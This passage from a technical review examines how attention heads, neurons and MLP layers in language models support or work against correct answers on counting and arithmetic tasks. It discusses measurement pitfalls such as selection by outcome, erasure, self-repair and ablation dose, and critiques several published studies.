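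| Model | Accuracy, three parentheses | Accuracy, four parentheses | Heads reliable for one length | Heads reliable for several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | 38 | 4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 1% | 18 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 100% | 83% | 23 | 4 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 98% | 87% | 27 | 7 |

The best evidence for the competition account is head 30.0 of CodeLlama, which was correct almost 100% of the time for all four lengths. The whole model failed on 13% of prompts with four parentheses, so this head must have supported the right token on most of those failures. Other components outweighed it, so the model could fail without the head's contribution changing sign.

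Most of the other reliable heads are specialists. A head that always favours a single closing parenthesis would score 100% on one length and 0% on the other three. It favours the same token on every input, so whether it helps or hurts depends on the right answer. The scores therefore show components that are right on some inputs and wrong on others, although the study presents them as mechanisms of different quality. They don't show how often this happens, because a specialist that is correct on 69% of prompts of a second length counts the same as one that is never correct there. The test is also strict, since a head can fail it by favouring one wrong token while still supporting the right token over the wrong one that the model writes.

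A component can also keep the same polarity across inputs because its activity changes. Neuron 11 in CodeLlama's layer 19 adds a fixed vector that raises the tokens for three and four parentheses and lowers the token for one. Its activity averages −1.04 when one parenthesis is right and +1.29 when four are right. The negative value reverses the vector, so the neuron supports the right token in both cases. But a neuron can only strengthen, weaken or reverse its vector, so only the tokens at the two ends of its ranking can come first. No neuron in any of the seven models was reliable for more than two lengths.

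Even components that favour the right token usually also raise wrong ones. In a second test, Rai and colleagues counted a token as promoted if its score reached at least half of the component's highest score for any token. Some components promoted the right token on most prompts where it was right, but none did so selectively. The model's answer therefore depends on small differences in how much many components raise overlapping sets of tokens.

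### Strengthening the reliable heads

Rai and colleagues then ranked the components, first by the number of lengths for which they were reliable and then by how selectively they promoted the right token. They multiplied the outputs of the highest-ranked components by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on three and four parentheses from 0% to about 100%. With 60 heads, every model reached about 100% on every length, except GPT-2 small on four parentheses. The researchers strengthened the same heads whatever the right answer was, so they did not need to know it in advance, unlike in the experiment that redirected attention in the coloured-objects task.

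Strengthening 20 heads did little harm to general programming ability. On a standard set of programming problems, accuracy rose from 11.6% to 17.1% in Llama 2 and changed by less than a percentage point in CodeLlama and Pythia.

These results show that strengthening the models' existing support for the right token was enough to produce it. They are weaker evidence that faulty components caused the errors, because a large enough push toward the right token would correct an error whatever its cause. Weakening the specialists while leaving the reliable heads unchanged would test that claim more directly. The choice of heads was also not unique, since two non-overlapping sets of four heads in Pythia each raised accuracy to about 100%.

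### Eight apples or ten

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) credits right and wrong answers to different layers. The main prompt lists the word "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, and asks how many times it appears. Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, answers "8". Given a list of ten different words and asked how many there are, it correctly answers "10".

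Venkatesh used the logit lens to find the top-ranked number before and after the attention heads and the MLP layer in every layer. With ten apples, "12" ranks first before and after layer 14's attention heads. After that layer's MLP layer, "8" ranks first, and it stays there until the end. With ten different words, the MLP layer in layer 16 moves "10" into first place. Venkatesh concludes that two adjacent MLP layers produce the failure and the success.

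The evidence for this division is weak. Layer 15 lies between the two layers, and each result comes from a different prompt, so the results do not show two layers competing over one answer. The top-ranked number is also a coarse measure, because a layer can support a number without moving it to first place. Layer 16 could be doing this with ten apples, where "10" stays among the top five candidates through the last three layers.

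For lists of eight to fifteen apples, "12" is the leading answer before layer 14 and "8" is the leading answer after it. The next table shows what Llama-3.2-1B answered normally and after Venkatesh zeroed the output of layer 14's MLP.

| Apples in the list | Normal answer | Answer without layer 14's MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 |

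Removing the layer never corrects an error. For the two longest lists, it replaces one wrong number with another. For nine to eleven apples, it changes nothing, so other parts of the model must also support "8". With eight apples, "8" is the right answer, and removing the layer makes the model get it wrong. The layer that Venkatesh blames for the failure thus also produces a right answer, apparently by promoting "8" whatever the list length in this range.

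### A reversal in the larger Llama model

Llama-3.2-3B answers "14" to the prompt with ten apples. The MLP in layer 22 makes "14" the leading answer, layer 24 replaces it with "10", and the MLP in layer 26 restores "14". Separating the apples with commas, line breaks or vertical bars makes the model answer correctly.

Venkatesh measured how much layer 26's MLP adds to "14" relative to "10". The table reverses the sign of these figures so that positive values favor the right answer, which is "10" in every row.

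| Format | Layer 26's contribution toward "10" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces | −1.75 | 14 |
| Commas | +4.13 | 10 |
| Line breaks | +2.13 | 10 |
| Vertical bars | +3.13 | 10 |
| Spaces, question reworded as "how many" | −1.06 | 10 |

The first four rows show a polarity flip between a failure and several successes with the same right answer. When the separator changes, the layer pushes the other way. Venkatesh describes it as disengaged, but a disengaged layer would contribute about zero. The layer is not a stamp, and a simple amplifier doesn't fit either, because with spaces the layer pushes toward "14" although "10" is ahead when the residual stream reaches it. The separator must change something else in the layer's input, which Venkatesh did not identify.

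In the last row, the layer still favours "14" but the model answers "10", so the flip does not fully determine the answer. All these figures come from a single prompt per format. Running the same prompt with ten random seeds added no information, because the model always picked its most probable token.

Replacing layer 26's MLP output with its average on lists of different words gave the right answer for nine and eleven apples, but "11" for ten and "13" for twelve. Layer 26 therefore matters more than layer 14 does in the smaller model, but replacing its output does not restore reliable counting.

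### A readable count is not always a suppressed one

Venkatesh argues that the models represent the right count and then overwrite it. Linear probes recovered the number of apples from almost every layer of Llama-3.2-1B. But Venkatesh trained them on only 13 prompts, one for each number of apples from 3 to 15, and each extra apple makes the prompt one token longer. The probes may have detected the position of the last token, which a model can represent without counting.

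A model could fail to use a real count even if no component works against it. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) found that probes could read counts from Qwen3-8B almost perfectly, but in a direction nearly perpendicular to the digits' unembedding vectors, so the information hardly affected the digits' logits. Retraining only those nine vectors raised next-token accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model had to choose among digits, and accuracy was 60.3% when it could choose any token. But when the retrained model generated its answers freely, they were never correct.

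A small adjustment to the attention layers worked much better, reaching 83.1% accuracy in free generation. This suggests that part of the problem lies in moving the count to the position where the model answers. Garcia's probes read from the positions of the counted words, but the model answers from the last position in the prompt. On this account, the model fails to give the right answer because that answer never receives enough support, and there may be no layer that suppresses it.

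### Letters in a word

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) report suppression in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. They asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how often a letter occurs in a word, using 10,000 prompts whose correct answers were split evenly among one, two and three. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B answered "1" to nearly everything, while Llama-3.2-3B spread its answers almost evenly across the three numbers.

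To find where the right count loses, the researchers took about 100 wrong answers per model and used the logit lens to track

gap = P(the model's answer) − P(the right answer).

In Qwen, the MLP in the second-to-last layer widened the gap between the wrong and right answers by about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention heads by 9 and its MLP by 8. In Llama, the last MLP accounted for nearly all of the late increase, about 7.5 points. Datta and colleagues call these components a *negative circuit*, meaning one that lowers the right answer. But a component can also widen the gap by raising the wrong answer without changing the right one.

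A more serious limitation is that the measurement covers only errors, and selecting prompts by outcome makes late layers look harmful. It can't be extended to right answers, because there the model's answer and the right answer are the same token, so the gap between them is zero after every layer. To include right answers, one could use a fixed pair of numbers and measure how far each late layer pushes toward "1" over "2" on words where the letter occurs once and on words where it occurs twice. Since Qwen nearly always writes "1", its last layers probably push toward "1" in both groups, which would make them helpful for a third of the prompts. Llama's answers vary, so for Llama one would have to compare right and wrong answers to words with the same count.

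A patching experiment by Datta and colleagues comes closer to testing cases where the model is right. They used pairs of prompts with different right counts, and kept only pairs in which the model favoured the right count on the first prompt. They then patched components one at a time from the first prompt into the second. Patching one late head in Qwen2.5-3B moved the answer 10% to 15% away from the first prompt's count, so this head may work against the right count even when the model favours it. But as with the driving heads in vision-language models, the head could support the first prompt's count on both prompts and support it less on the first.

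### Late layers that correct mistakes

Late layers can also have the opposite effect. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, studied prompts on which the middle layers favour a wrong answer and the last layers correct it, a process Deng calls *late rescue*. The prompts came in pairs that differ in one detail, such as a negation, so that the right answer changes from one candidate to the other. Let m_a and m_b be the logit difference between the two candidates in the two versions, read with the logit lens after a given layer. Deng tracked

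D = m_a − m_b

through the network. A *wrong-dip* is a stretch in the middle layers where D has the opposite sign from its final value. The models chose correctly on at least 97% of pairs, so the final value is nearly always right.

To check that the dip wasn't just an artefact of the logit lens, Deng copied middle-layer states into a neutral prompt, where they made the model produce the wrong word. The check mattered most for Llama-3-8B, where the logit lens indicated a dip of 0.72 but the copied states indicated only 0.023. Readings of intermediate layers in the counting studies could be similarly exaggerated, especially for Llama models.

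Deng then switched off the last 15% of layers, about four of the 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. On questions about who did what to whom, this reversed 29.3% of answers among the third of pairs with the largest dips and 3.4% among the third with the smallest. For negation, the figures were 11.0% and 0%. The late layers therefore matter most where the middle layers favor the wrong answer.

The layers that rescue right answers overlap with those that seem to suppress them. Datta and colleagues found the same pattern of late suppression in Qwen2.5-7B. The part that Deng switched off includes the last two layers, where Datta and colleagues located most of the suppression in the smaller Qwen model. But neither study measured the same layers on both tasks, so different heads and neurons within those layers could produce the two effects.

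A single operation could have both effects. A layer that opposes whatever earlier layers favour would support the right answer when they are wrong and suppress it when they are right. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) offers some evidence that layers behave this way. It reports that strengthening or weakening one layer's output before it reached the next made the next layer's opposition rise or fall roughly in proportion. Removing the output entirely made the next layer push in the direction it had previously opposed. However, that reversal was strongest in earlier layers and concerned the layers' whole outputs, only a small part of which may affect the answer.

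A pure stamp, meaning a layer that always adds the same amount to the same candidate, can't explain late rescue. If the layer adds 2 logits, m_a and m_b both rise by 2 and D stays the same. So if Qwen's last layers push toward "1" regardless of the word, that push is not the operation Deng measured, even if the same layers produce both. A layer that rescues some answers can also harm others. For example, the rescue layer that Agarwal and colleagues found in a larger Qwen model can also support a wrong plus.

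One could distinguish these possibilities by measuring each late layer's contribution on both tasks in the same model and sorting the prompts by which answer the middle layers favour. The sign of a late layer's contribution would change with the favoured answer if the layer opposes the middle layers, but not if it always pushes in the same direction.

### One counting error with different causes

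Any such result might hold for only one model. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items and asked for the number of items. The models failed in different ways:

- Qwen 14B and 32B, a reasoning model derived from Qwen 32B, and Gemma 27B often replaced an odd number with a nearby even one.
- OLMo 32B concentrated its errors on a few middling numbers.
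- Llama 70B counted too low.
- Qwen 72B showed only a weak preference for even numbers.

Qwen 32B is the most extreme example. It was right on all 20 lists of ten common English words but on only one of the 20 lists of eleven.

All seven models did better on lists of random strings than on lists of common words, even though the strings contain about four times as many tokens per item. This suggests that the errors don't arise because long or unusual words consist of several tokens. Random strings are also easier to tell apart, however, so the result doesn't rule out every explanation based on the input. Asking Qwen 32B, Gemma 27B and OLMo 32B to list the items before answering removed nearly all the errors.

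The researchers tested whether models that make the same error do so for the same reason. They multiplied the output of one late MLP layer by −0.5, which reverses it and halves its size. They chose the best layer using half of the failures with odd numbers, then tested it on the other half. This corrected 20% of failures in Qwen 32B and 25% in Qwen 14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 27B. An earlier test on eight Gemma failures had given a rate of about 69%, which the researchers attribute to choosing the layer on the same eight cases.

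This is good evidence that the fix for Qwen doesn't work in Gemma, but weaker evidence that the two models are biased toward even numbers for different reasons. Several of Gemma's MLP layers might share the push toward even numbers, as fifteen layers share the wrong sign in Phi-4. Reversing one layer would then have little effect, even if the push arose in the same way as in Qwen.

In Qwen 32B, the late MLP layer tends to push answers toward even numbers. Reversing and halving its output corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 right answers wrong. Varying its strength between zero and 1.25 times normal instead gave results ranging from 75.5% accuracy on even-length lists and 65.3% on odd-length lists to 86.5% and 58.1%, respectively. The unmodified model's accuracies, about 84% and 59% when averaged over the published results, are close to the second pair. Overall, the layer therefore seems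 to help on even-length lists and hurt on odd-length ones.

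## How to tell a real sign reversal from a measurement artefact

Several of the reversals described so far come from comparing a model's right answers with its errors, and that comparison is biased. The components' contributions toward the right answer sum to a negative number on every error, so inputs with low contributions tend to end up among the errors. A component's average contribution will therefore usually be lower on errors, even if the component plays no special role in causing them.

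### Selection by outcome

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Two components alone decide an answer, and their contributions are independent and normally distributed across inputs, each with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the contributions has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so it is negative on 24% of inputs.

| | All inputs | Right answers | Errors |
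|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs | 100% | 76% | 24% |
| Average contribution of each component | +0.50 | +0.79 | −0.42 |
| Correlation between the two contributions | 0 | −0.30 | −0.62 |

Both components meet the definition of a polarity flip, but neither has a second role or responds to anything that makes an input hard. On errors, one component's contribution also tends to be high when the other's is low, so a researcher who studied only errors might wrongly conclude that one compensates for the other.

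Separating right answers from errors has the largest effect on the components that vary most. Among independent components like these, one with twice the standard deviation of another falls four times as far on errors. A search for the components that change most between right answers and errors will therefore favour those that vary most anyway.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give an exact formula for this kind of bias. They studied tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. One model, GLM-5.3, scored 7.4 percentage points higher when they counted only its correct answers. For any measured quantity A, with C equal to 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong,

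average of A on right answers − average of A on all inputs = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1).

The formula is plain algebra, so it also holds when A is a component's contribution. In the example, dividing the covariance (0.22) by the probability of a right answer (0.76) gives the rise of 0.29, from +0.50 to +0.79.

Pan and Pan also split the covariance into a part that arises between different kinds of input and a part that remains within each kind. The number of operations in a problem accounted for 43% of GLM-5.3's gap. We can apply the same split to Qwen's layer 75, the stamp whose average contribution appeared to flip sign between correct determinants and errors. By Agarwal and colleagues' figures, about 55% of the gap between the two averages arises because minus was the right sign more often among the correct answers. The rest remains when we compare only problems with the same right sign, but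 within those groups the contribution differs between correct answers and errors only in size.

### Separating selection from a real change

The simplest control is to check whether successes show the same pattern. In the forbidden-word study, the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this pattern does not explain the failures.

Sorting inputs by the right answer as well as by outcome removes the false sign flips that stamps produce, but it would not help with the two components in the example, because the right answer there could be the same token on every input.

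Researchers also need to choose components on one sample and test them on another. Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had any average effect on errors, and each measurement had a standard error of 0.10 logits. The most negative head would still measure about −0.26 logits by chance. On a second sample, the expected measurement for that head would be zero.

*When Context Changes* (2026) applies this control to prompts that assign a value and later overwrite it, where models sometimes answer with an old value. Removing heads selected for promoting old values corrected 38.4% of the errors not used to select them, compared with 8.7% for random heads from the same layers. But removing heads selected for promoting the current value caused no more old-value errors than removing random heads. A head that attribution identifies as promoting a value may therefore have little effect on the answer.

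#### Matching by margin

Errors tend to be close decisions, which small disturbances can change. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired each error with a correct answer that had the same gap between the model's top two candidates, to within 0.1 logits. They used these pairs to compare how often circuits reproduce the model's right and wrong choices.

In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit with 2% of the model's connections agreed with the model on 80.0% of the science questions in the ARC-Challenge benchmark that the model answered correctly, but on only 54.9% of those it got wrong. Among correct answers matched to the errors for how close the decision was, agreement fell to 46.7%. The circuit's apparent weakness on errors was therefore a weakness on close decisions.

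Matching narrowed the gaps in indirect object identification but did not remove them. The gap between agreement on right answers and agreement on errors shrank from 84.3 to 80.1 points for the manual circuit and from 57.4 to 39.5 points for the EAP-IG circuit. Matching also discards data when similar pairs are rare. It kept 805 of the 884 errors on indirect object identification but only 20 of the 56 errors on a subtraction task.

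Matching successes and errors by the size of their margins reduces the selection effect on a single component's contribution but does not remove it. A success with a margin of +1 and an error with a margin of −1 are equally close decisions, but their summed contributions still differ by 2. In the invented example, each component would average +0.5 on such successes and −0.5 on such errors, so its sign would still flip. At margins of +0.1 and −0.1, selection alone would change each average by only 0.1. If a component's contribution changes by a full logit between such narrow successes and errors, selection is a poor explanation, and the other components must together change by nearly as much in the opposite direction.

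#### Swapping activations

Even a difference that survives these controls is only a correlation. An unfamiliar word might lower a head's output and separately disrupt a later layer, in which case the head would look different on errors without causing any. *CRAFT* (2026), which traces failures in medical vision-language models, expresses the problem as

average answer score when a head's output is a = average score when an experimenter sets it to a + bias.

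The bias comes from anything that affects both the head and the answer by separate routes. Copying the head's output from a successful run into a failed one removes the bias, because the experimenter now sets what the head outputs.

An experiment that copies a component's output in only one direction, from failures into successes or the reverse, can miss a component that matters. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two components, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. Copying one component's output from a failure into a success changes nothing, because the other component still works, but copying either one's output from a success into a failure restores the answer. The results are reversed if the answer needs both components. Copying one faulty output into a success then breaks it, while copying one good output into a failure isn't enough to repair it.

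The two prompts should also have the same right answer and the same main wrong answer. Otherwise the swap may simply push the model toward a different token, as happened when Agarwal and colleagues averaged over correct answers with a different mix of signs.

### Contributions that later layers erase

Direct logit attribution assumes that whatever a component writes to the residual stream is still there at the end. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear exception in a small model with four layers. To measure how much of a head's output b remains in the stream a, they calculated

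(a · b) / ‖b‖²,

which is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if it is gone.

For head 0.2, which is in the first layer, the value stayed close to 1 through the first two layers and fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together erased about 91% of head 0.2's output. When the researchers stopped the six heads from reading what head 0.2 had written, the value stayed at 0.91, so the erasure is mostly a response to head 0.2's output.

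Direct attribution counts head 0.2's output and its erasure by six later heads as if both affected the answer. Head 0.2 therefore appears to push toward some token, and the later heads appear to push against it. Across ordinary text, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of head 0.2's apparent contribution to the gap between the model's top two predictions.

The researchers then wrote prompts that make this misleading. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly scores "bottom" 1.07 logits above "top", and attribution assigns part of that lead to head 0.2. But when they replaced the head's input with 300 random pieces of unrelated text, its measured contribution hardly changed, so it can't have come from the head using the sentence. For four other heads with large contributions, the same replacement changed the result drastically.

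This kind of error can produce a false sign reversal. If the sentence were reworded so that "top" was right, head 0.2's constant output would count against the right answer, and the six erasing heads would seem to switch from harmful to helpful. With either wording, most of head 0.2's signal would be erased before it reached the model's output. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different right answers and also using activation patching, which takes into account how later components respond.

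### What ablation can hide or reverse

Ablation takes erasure into account, but it can create the appearance of a polarity flip. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that indiscriminate damage to a model tends to make its answers less decisive. Suppose that removing a component shrinks every logit difference by a fifth. A lead of +3 for the right answer falls to +2.4, so the component seems helpful. On an error, a lead of −3 rises to −2.4, so the same component seems harmful. Removing random components from the same layers shows how much of an effect is general damage. It also helps to check the two logits separately, because a real correction should raise the right answer's logit as well as lower the wrong one's.

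#### Self-repair

Later components may also make up for the ablated one. McGrath and colleagues (2023) and Rushing and Nanda (2024) did the early work on this. McGrath and colleagues use a simple model to show why an ablation effect of zero is ambiguous. In this model, an early component normally writes u, and the output is the sum of what it and a later component write.

- With *erasure*, the later component always writes the opposite of the early one, so the output is 0 whether or not the early component is there.
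- With *self-repair*, the later component normally writes nothing but writes u if the early one is missing, so the output is always u.

Removing the early component leaves the output unchanged under both erasure and self-repair. With erasure, a later component was already cancelling the early component's contribution, u, so the early component had no net influence. With self-repair, the early component supplied the whole answer, and the later component replaces that contribution once it is removed. The later component's contribution in the intact model distinguishes the two cases, because it is −u with erasure and 0 with self-repair.

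Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads on a million tokens of ordinary text and found that how much later components compensated varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the original loss. If a head adds 0.5 to the right answer and later components respond to its removal by adding 0.7, the right answer gains 0.2, so ablation makes a helpful head look harmful. If such overcorrection were more common on errors than on successes, the head would appear to change sign even though its direct contribution did not.

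The final normalisation can cause this on its own. Suppose a component contributes c to a logit z, and removing it changes the number that divides the stream from ρ to ρ′. If nothing else reacts, the logit changes by

(ρ/ρ′ − 1) · z − (ρ/ρ′) · c.

Removing a component usually makes the stream smaller, so ρ/ρ′ tends to be slightly above 1. With an invented logit of z = 15, a contribution of c = 0.2 and a ratio of 1.02, removing the component raises the logit by about 0.10, even though the component was helping. The same formula applies to the lead of one answer over another, but the lead is usually much smaller than a logit. If the lead is 3, with the same c and ratio, removing the component correctly lowers it by 0.14. This is another reason to measure logit differences. Rushing and Nanda also suggest holding the normalisation fixed and not replacing the component's output with zeros, since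 that changes the stream's size most.

One estimate is that normalisation might account for about 30% of self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues put its share at 4.5% or less in the cases they checked, but they mainly replaced a neuron's value with one from an opposite statement, which doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream.

#### How strong is an ablation?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that zero, average and random replacements are all doses of the same intervention, whose strength the experimenter does not control. Let a be a neuron's activity on a true statement, a′ its activity on the matching false one, and m their midpoint. Replacing the activity with v gives a dose of

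λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a).

λ is 1 for the intact neuron, 0 for a neuron with no preference, and −1 for a neuron that has switched to the opposite statement's value.

Suppose the neuron's activity is 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one. Replacing it with the average, 5, gives λ = 0, which removes the neuron's signal as intended. Replacing it with zero gives λ = −5, which is a signal for "false" five times as strong as a false statement normally produces.

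The dose also determines the sign of later components. Between −1 and 1, Ahmad and colleagues found that most of those they tested followed a straight line,

contribution = b + γλ,

with b and γ fixed for each component and kind of statement. (They fitted the lines at three doses and then predicted the results at two others.) With b = 0.5 and γ = −1, for instance, a component contributes −0.5 in the intact model and +0.5 once the earlier signal is gone. The experimenter causes that reversal, so it is not a polarity flip between ordinary inputs.

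The number of components removed also matters. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten information-retrieving heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. As more heads were removed, the contribution of backup heads grew and copy suppression fell almost to zero. The role a backup or suppressing head appears to have under ablation therefore depends on what else is missing.

To find backup heads that a single ablation misses, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures heads again after removing a main group S. It defines the repair that head u supplies as

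score with S removed − score with S removed and u held at its original output.

In 11 of 12 tests, the heads whose contributions grew more after the removal also tended to account for more of this repair. Holding later components fixed in this way can show whether an apparent reversal comes from the ablated head or from later components that change when it is removed.

### When averages and scores cancel opposite effects

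Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over varied prompts, which cancels false contributions that point in different directions on different prompts. But it also cancels real contributions that change sign. A head that adds 1 on half the inputs and subtracts 1 on the other half has an average contribution of zero. The two Pythia heads that support facts in some categories and falsehoods in others averaged close to zero for this reason.

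Averaging the absolute values of a component's contributions discards their direction and can make noise look like an effect. For example, normally distributed noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 has an average absolute value of about 0.8. Reporting the full distribution is better, as is splitting the inputs by something known beforehand, such as the type of question. Splitting them by the sign of the measured contribution would guarantee an apparent reversal, even if the contributions were only noise.

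Opposite contributions also distort the scores that researchers use to judge circuits. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a circuit can seem to recover a model's full performance with only half of the helpful components if it leaves out all the harmful ones. For example, if a model's three components contribute +2, +2 and −2 to the right answer's lead, the total is +2, and a circuit with just one of the helpful components matches it.

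| Components kept | Lead | Share of the model's lead | KL divergence from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2 | 100% | 0 |
| Both helpful ones | 4 | 200% | 0.13 |
| One helpful one | 2 | 100% | 0 |

A search for the largest lead would choose the circuit in the second row. KL divergence, which compares the full output probabilities, penalises that circuit for being more confident than the model. But KL divergence can't detect the problem in the third row, where two omissions cancel on the same prompt.

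KL divergence prevents cancellation between prompts. If a circuit's lead is too large on one prompt and too small on another, the average lead can still be perfect, but both prompts add to the divergence. However, KL divergence also counts probability changes unrelated to the task.

Minimising KL divergence doesn't ensure that a circuit reproduces the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues replaced everything outside the manual name-copying circuit with constants fitted to minimise KL divergence. The circuit then reproduced only 10.0% of the model's errors, compared with 15.2% when they used ordinary averages. KL divergence is also never negative, so by itself it can't show whether a component helps or hurts.

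### When the sign of an estimate is certain

Testing every component by intervention is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how the answer would respond to a very small change to a component. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that guarantees such an estimate has the right sign.

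They divide each head's output into the part that comes from the image and the part that comes from text. Let O be one of these parts and G the gradient of the answer's score with respect to the head's output. The estimated effect of the part is G · O, and the true effect is the fall in the score when the experimenter switches that part off. The two differ because the gradient changes as the part is turned down. If it changes at a rate of at most L, then

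|true effect − estimated effect| ≤ (L / 2) · ‖O‖.

The estimate's error is at most (L / 2) · ‖O‖, so its sign is correct whenever its absolute value exceeds that bound. With L = 0.1 and ‖O‖ = 4, the error is at most 0.2. If the estimate is −0.5, the true effect must be between −0.7 and −0.3, but if the estimate is −0.1, the true effect could be positive or negative.

In practice L is unknown, so Cheng and colleagues also compared estimates with actual interventions on 50 yes-or-no questions about images. The signs agreed in 93.1% of 1,600 cases for the image part and 90.4% for the text part. Identifying a reversal requires both signs to be correct. If mistakes were independent and a component never changed sign, estimates with 93.1% accuracy would still show a false reversal in about 13% of comparisons between two inputs.

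The guarantee covers only how the estimate relates to the intervention's effect. If switching off part of a head damages the model or triggers self-repair, that effect can be misleading even when the estimate has the right sign. Cheng and colleagues also measured effects toward "Yes" on yes-or-no questions, so to obtain a polarity, one would have to reverse the sign wherever "No" is the right answer.

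Cheng and colleagues also prove that attention weights alone can't determine the sign of a head's effect. Reversing a head's values while keeping its attention the same reverses its effect. In practice, even among the 10% of cases with the most attention to the image, the image part lowered the answer's score 51.5% of the time.

Measuring the values as well as the attention shows what has changed. *When Context Changes* does this for two heads in Pythia-160M. The *attention margin* below is the current value's attention score minus the highest score of any old value. The *copying margin* is how strongly the head would favour the current value's token if it attended there.

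| Head | Attention margin, correct | Attention margin, error | Copying margin, correct | Copying margin, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.10 | +1.70 | −0.26 | +0.67 | +0.64 |
| 8.2 | +1.86 | −6.31 | +0.20 | +0.18 |

When the model answers wrongly, both heads tend to attend more to an old value, while what they would copy from the current value hardly changes. Because the table compares right answers with errors, selection could exaggerate the fall in attention to the current value, but it would not easily explain why attention changes so much more than copying.

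### A procedure for establishing a reversal

1. Fix the right answer and the wrong answer to compare it with, and keep the same pair of tokens in both groups of inputs.
2. Choose the component, and predict the direction of its change, on one sample. Take all the reported figures from another.
3. Compare successes with errors, first at all margins and then at very small ones. Report the spread of contributions as well as their averages.
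4. Measure the direct contribution and the effect of ablation on the same inputs, using replacement values from similar prompts and random components from the same layers as a control. If the two signs disagree, hold later components fixed to see which of them are responsible.
5. Swap the component's output between successes and failures in both directions.
6. Identify what differs in the component's input, change only that, and check whether its direct contribution changes sign. If it does not, the cause of the reversal is still unknown, even if the reversal itself has passed every other test.

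## Whether shared components show a shared mechanism

We can be confident that a component helps on some inputs and hurts on others without knowing whether it works differently on the inputs where it hurts. Researchers sometimes try to settle this by comparing the list of components that matter for right answers with the list that matter for wrong ones. If the lists match, they conclude that one mechanism produces both. In a study of a well-known arithmetic error, the lists matched completely.

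### Is 9.11 bigger than 9.8?

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, examined why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sometimes calls 9.11 bigger than 9.8. The mistake depends on the format of the prompt. The model answers correctly when "Answer:" follows the question. It answers incorrectly when "Q:" comes before the question and "A:" after it, and nearly always in its own chat format. Sandoval reports three findings about how the model produces the two answers:

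- An automatic circuit search found that the right and wrong answers share 100% of their "primary edges", or main connections.
- In layer 25, neuron 788 is five times as active for the right answer, and neuron 1384 is four times as active for the wrong one.
- Copying layer 10's attention from the "Answer:" format into the "Q:" format corrects the mistake. Any eight of the layer's 16 even-numbered heads are enough, seven are too few, and odd-numbered heads alone never work.

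The evidence comes from very few questions. Sandoval ran each format 1,000 times, but always with the same two numbers and with the model choosing its most probable token. These runs should all give the same result, so repeating them adds little evidence. Four other pairs of numbers provide a better test. Only one of them, 10.9 and 10.11, also produced the mistake, and the repair failed on it. The repair therefore worked on one of the two pairs that needed it, although the study reports 80%.

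Sandoval calls the circuit search coarse-grained and doesn't report how many edges it compared. If the search treated whole layers as single units, almost any two questions would share all of them. Overlap was lower for sparse-autoencoder features, which are finer units. Of the 20 strongest features in each format, 16 were the same in layer 10 but only 2 in layer 7. The measured overlap between the two answers is therefore 100%, 80% or 10%, depending on the unit and the layer.

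A neuron whose activity rises from 1 to 5 pushes in the same direction, only harder, so the two neurons don't show a polarity flip. Sandoval calls them switches but does not report changing their activity to see whether the answer changed too. The layer has more than 14,000 neurons, so a few would probably differ this much between any two prompts.

The even-numbered heads are the strangest result, because a head's number has no meaning inside the model. A layer adds up its heads' outputs, so two heads could swap numbers and weights without changing what the model computes. (Llama's heads share keys and values in groups of four, which restricts such swaps, but each group contains two even and two odd heads, so an even head can still swap with an odd one.) Training therefore should not sort heads by parity. If exactly half of the 32 heads could repair the error and their numbers were random,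 the chance that they would be the even ones would be about one in 601 million. A quirk in the code that selects the heads is a more likely explanation. Renumbering the heads or testing mixed groups would have checked this, but Sandoval reports only all-even groups, all-odd groups and the full set.

The reported results are also hard to reconcile. One chart shows single even-numbered heads succeeding every time, but according to the text, seven together always fail. The study describes testing every combination within each group 50 times, which would take about 6.6 million runs, far more than seems possible in the listed four to five hours of computing.

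Despite these problems, the results may support a more modest claim, that layer 10's attention carries information about the format that helps decide the answer to this one question. Copying the attention of the whole layer changed the answer both from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

### What overlap leaves out

Researchers usually measure the overlap of two circuits by their *Jaccard similarity*, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Large circuits overlap by chance. If each keeps a random fraction f of the model's connections, the expected similarity is about

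f / (2 − f).

Two random circuits that each keep 90% of the connections would score 0.82, while two that keep 5% would score 0.03.

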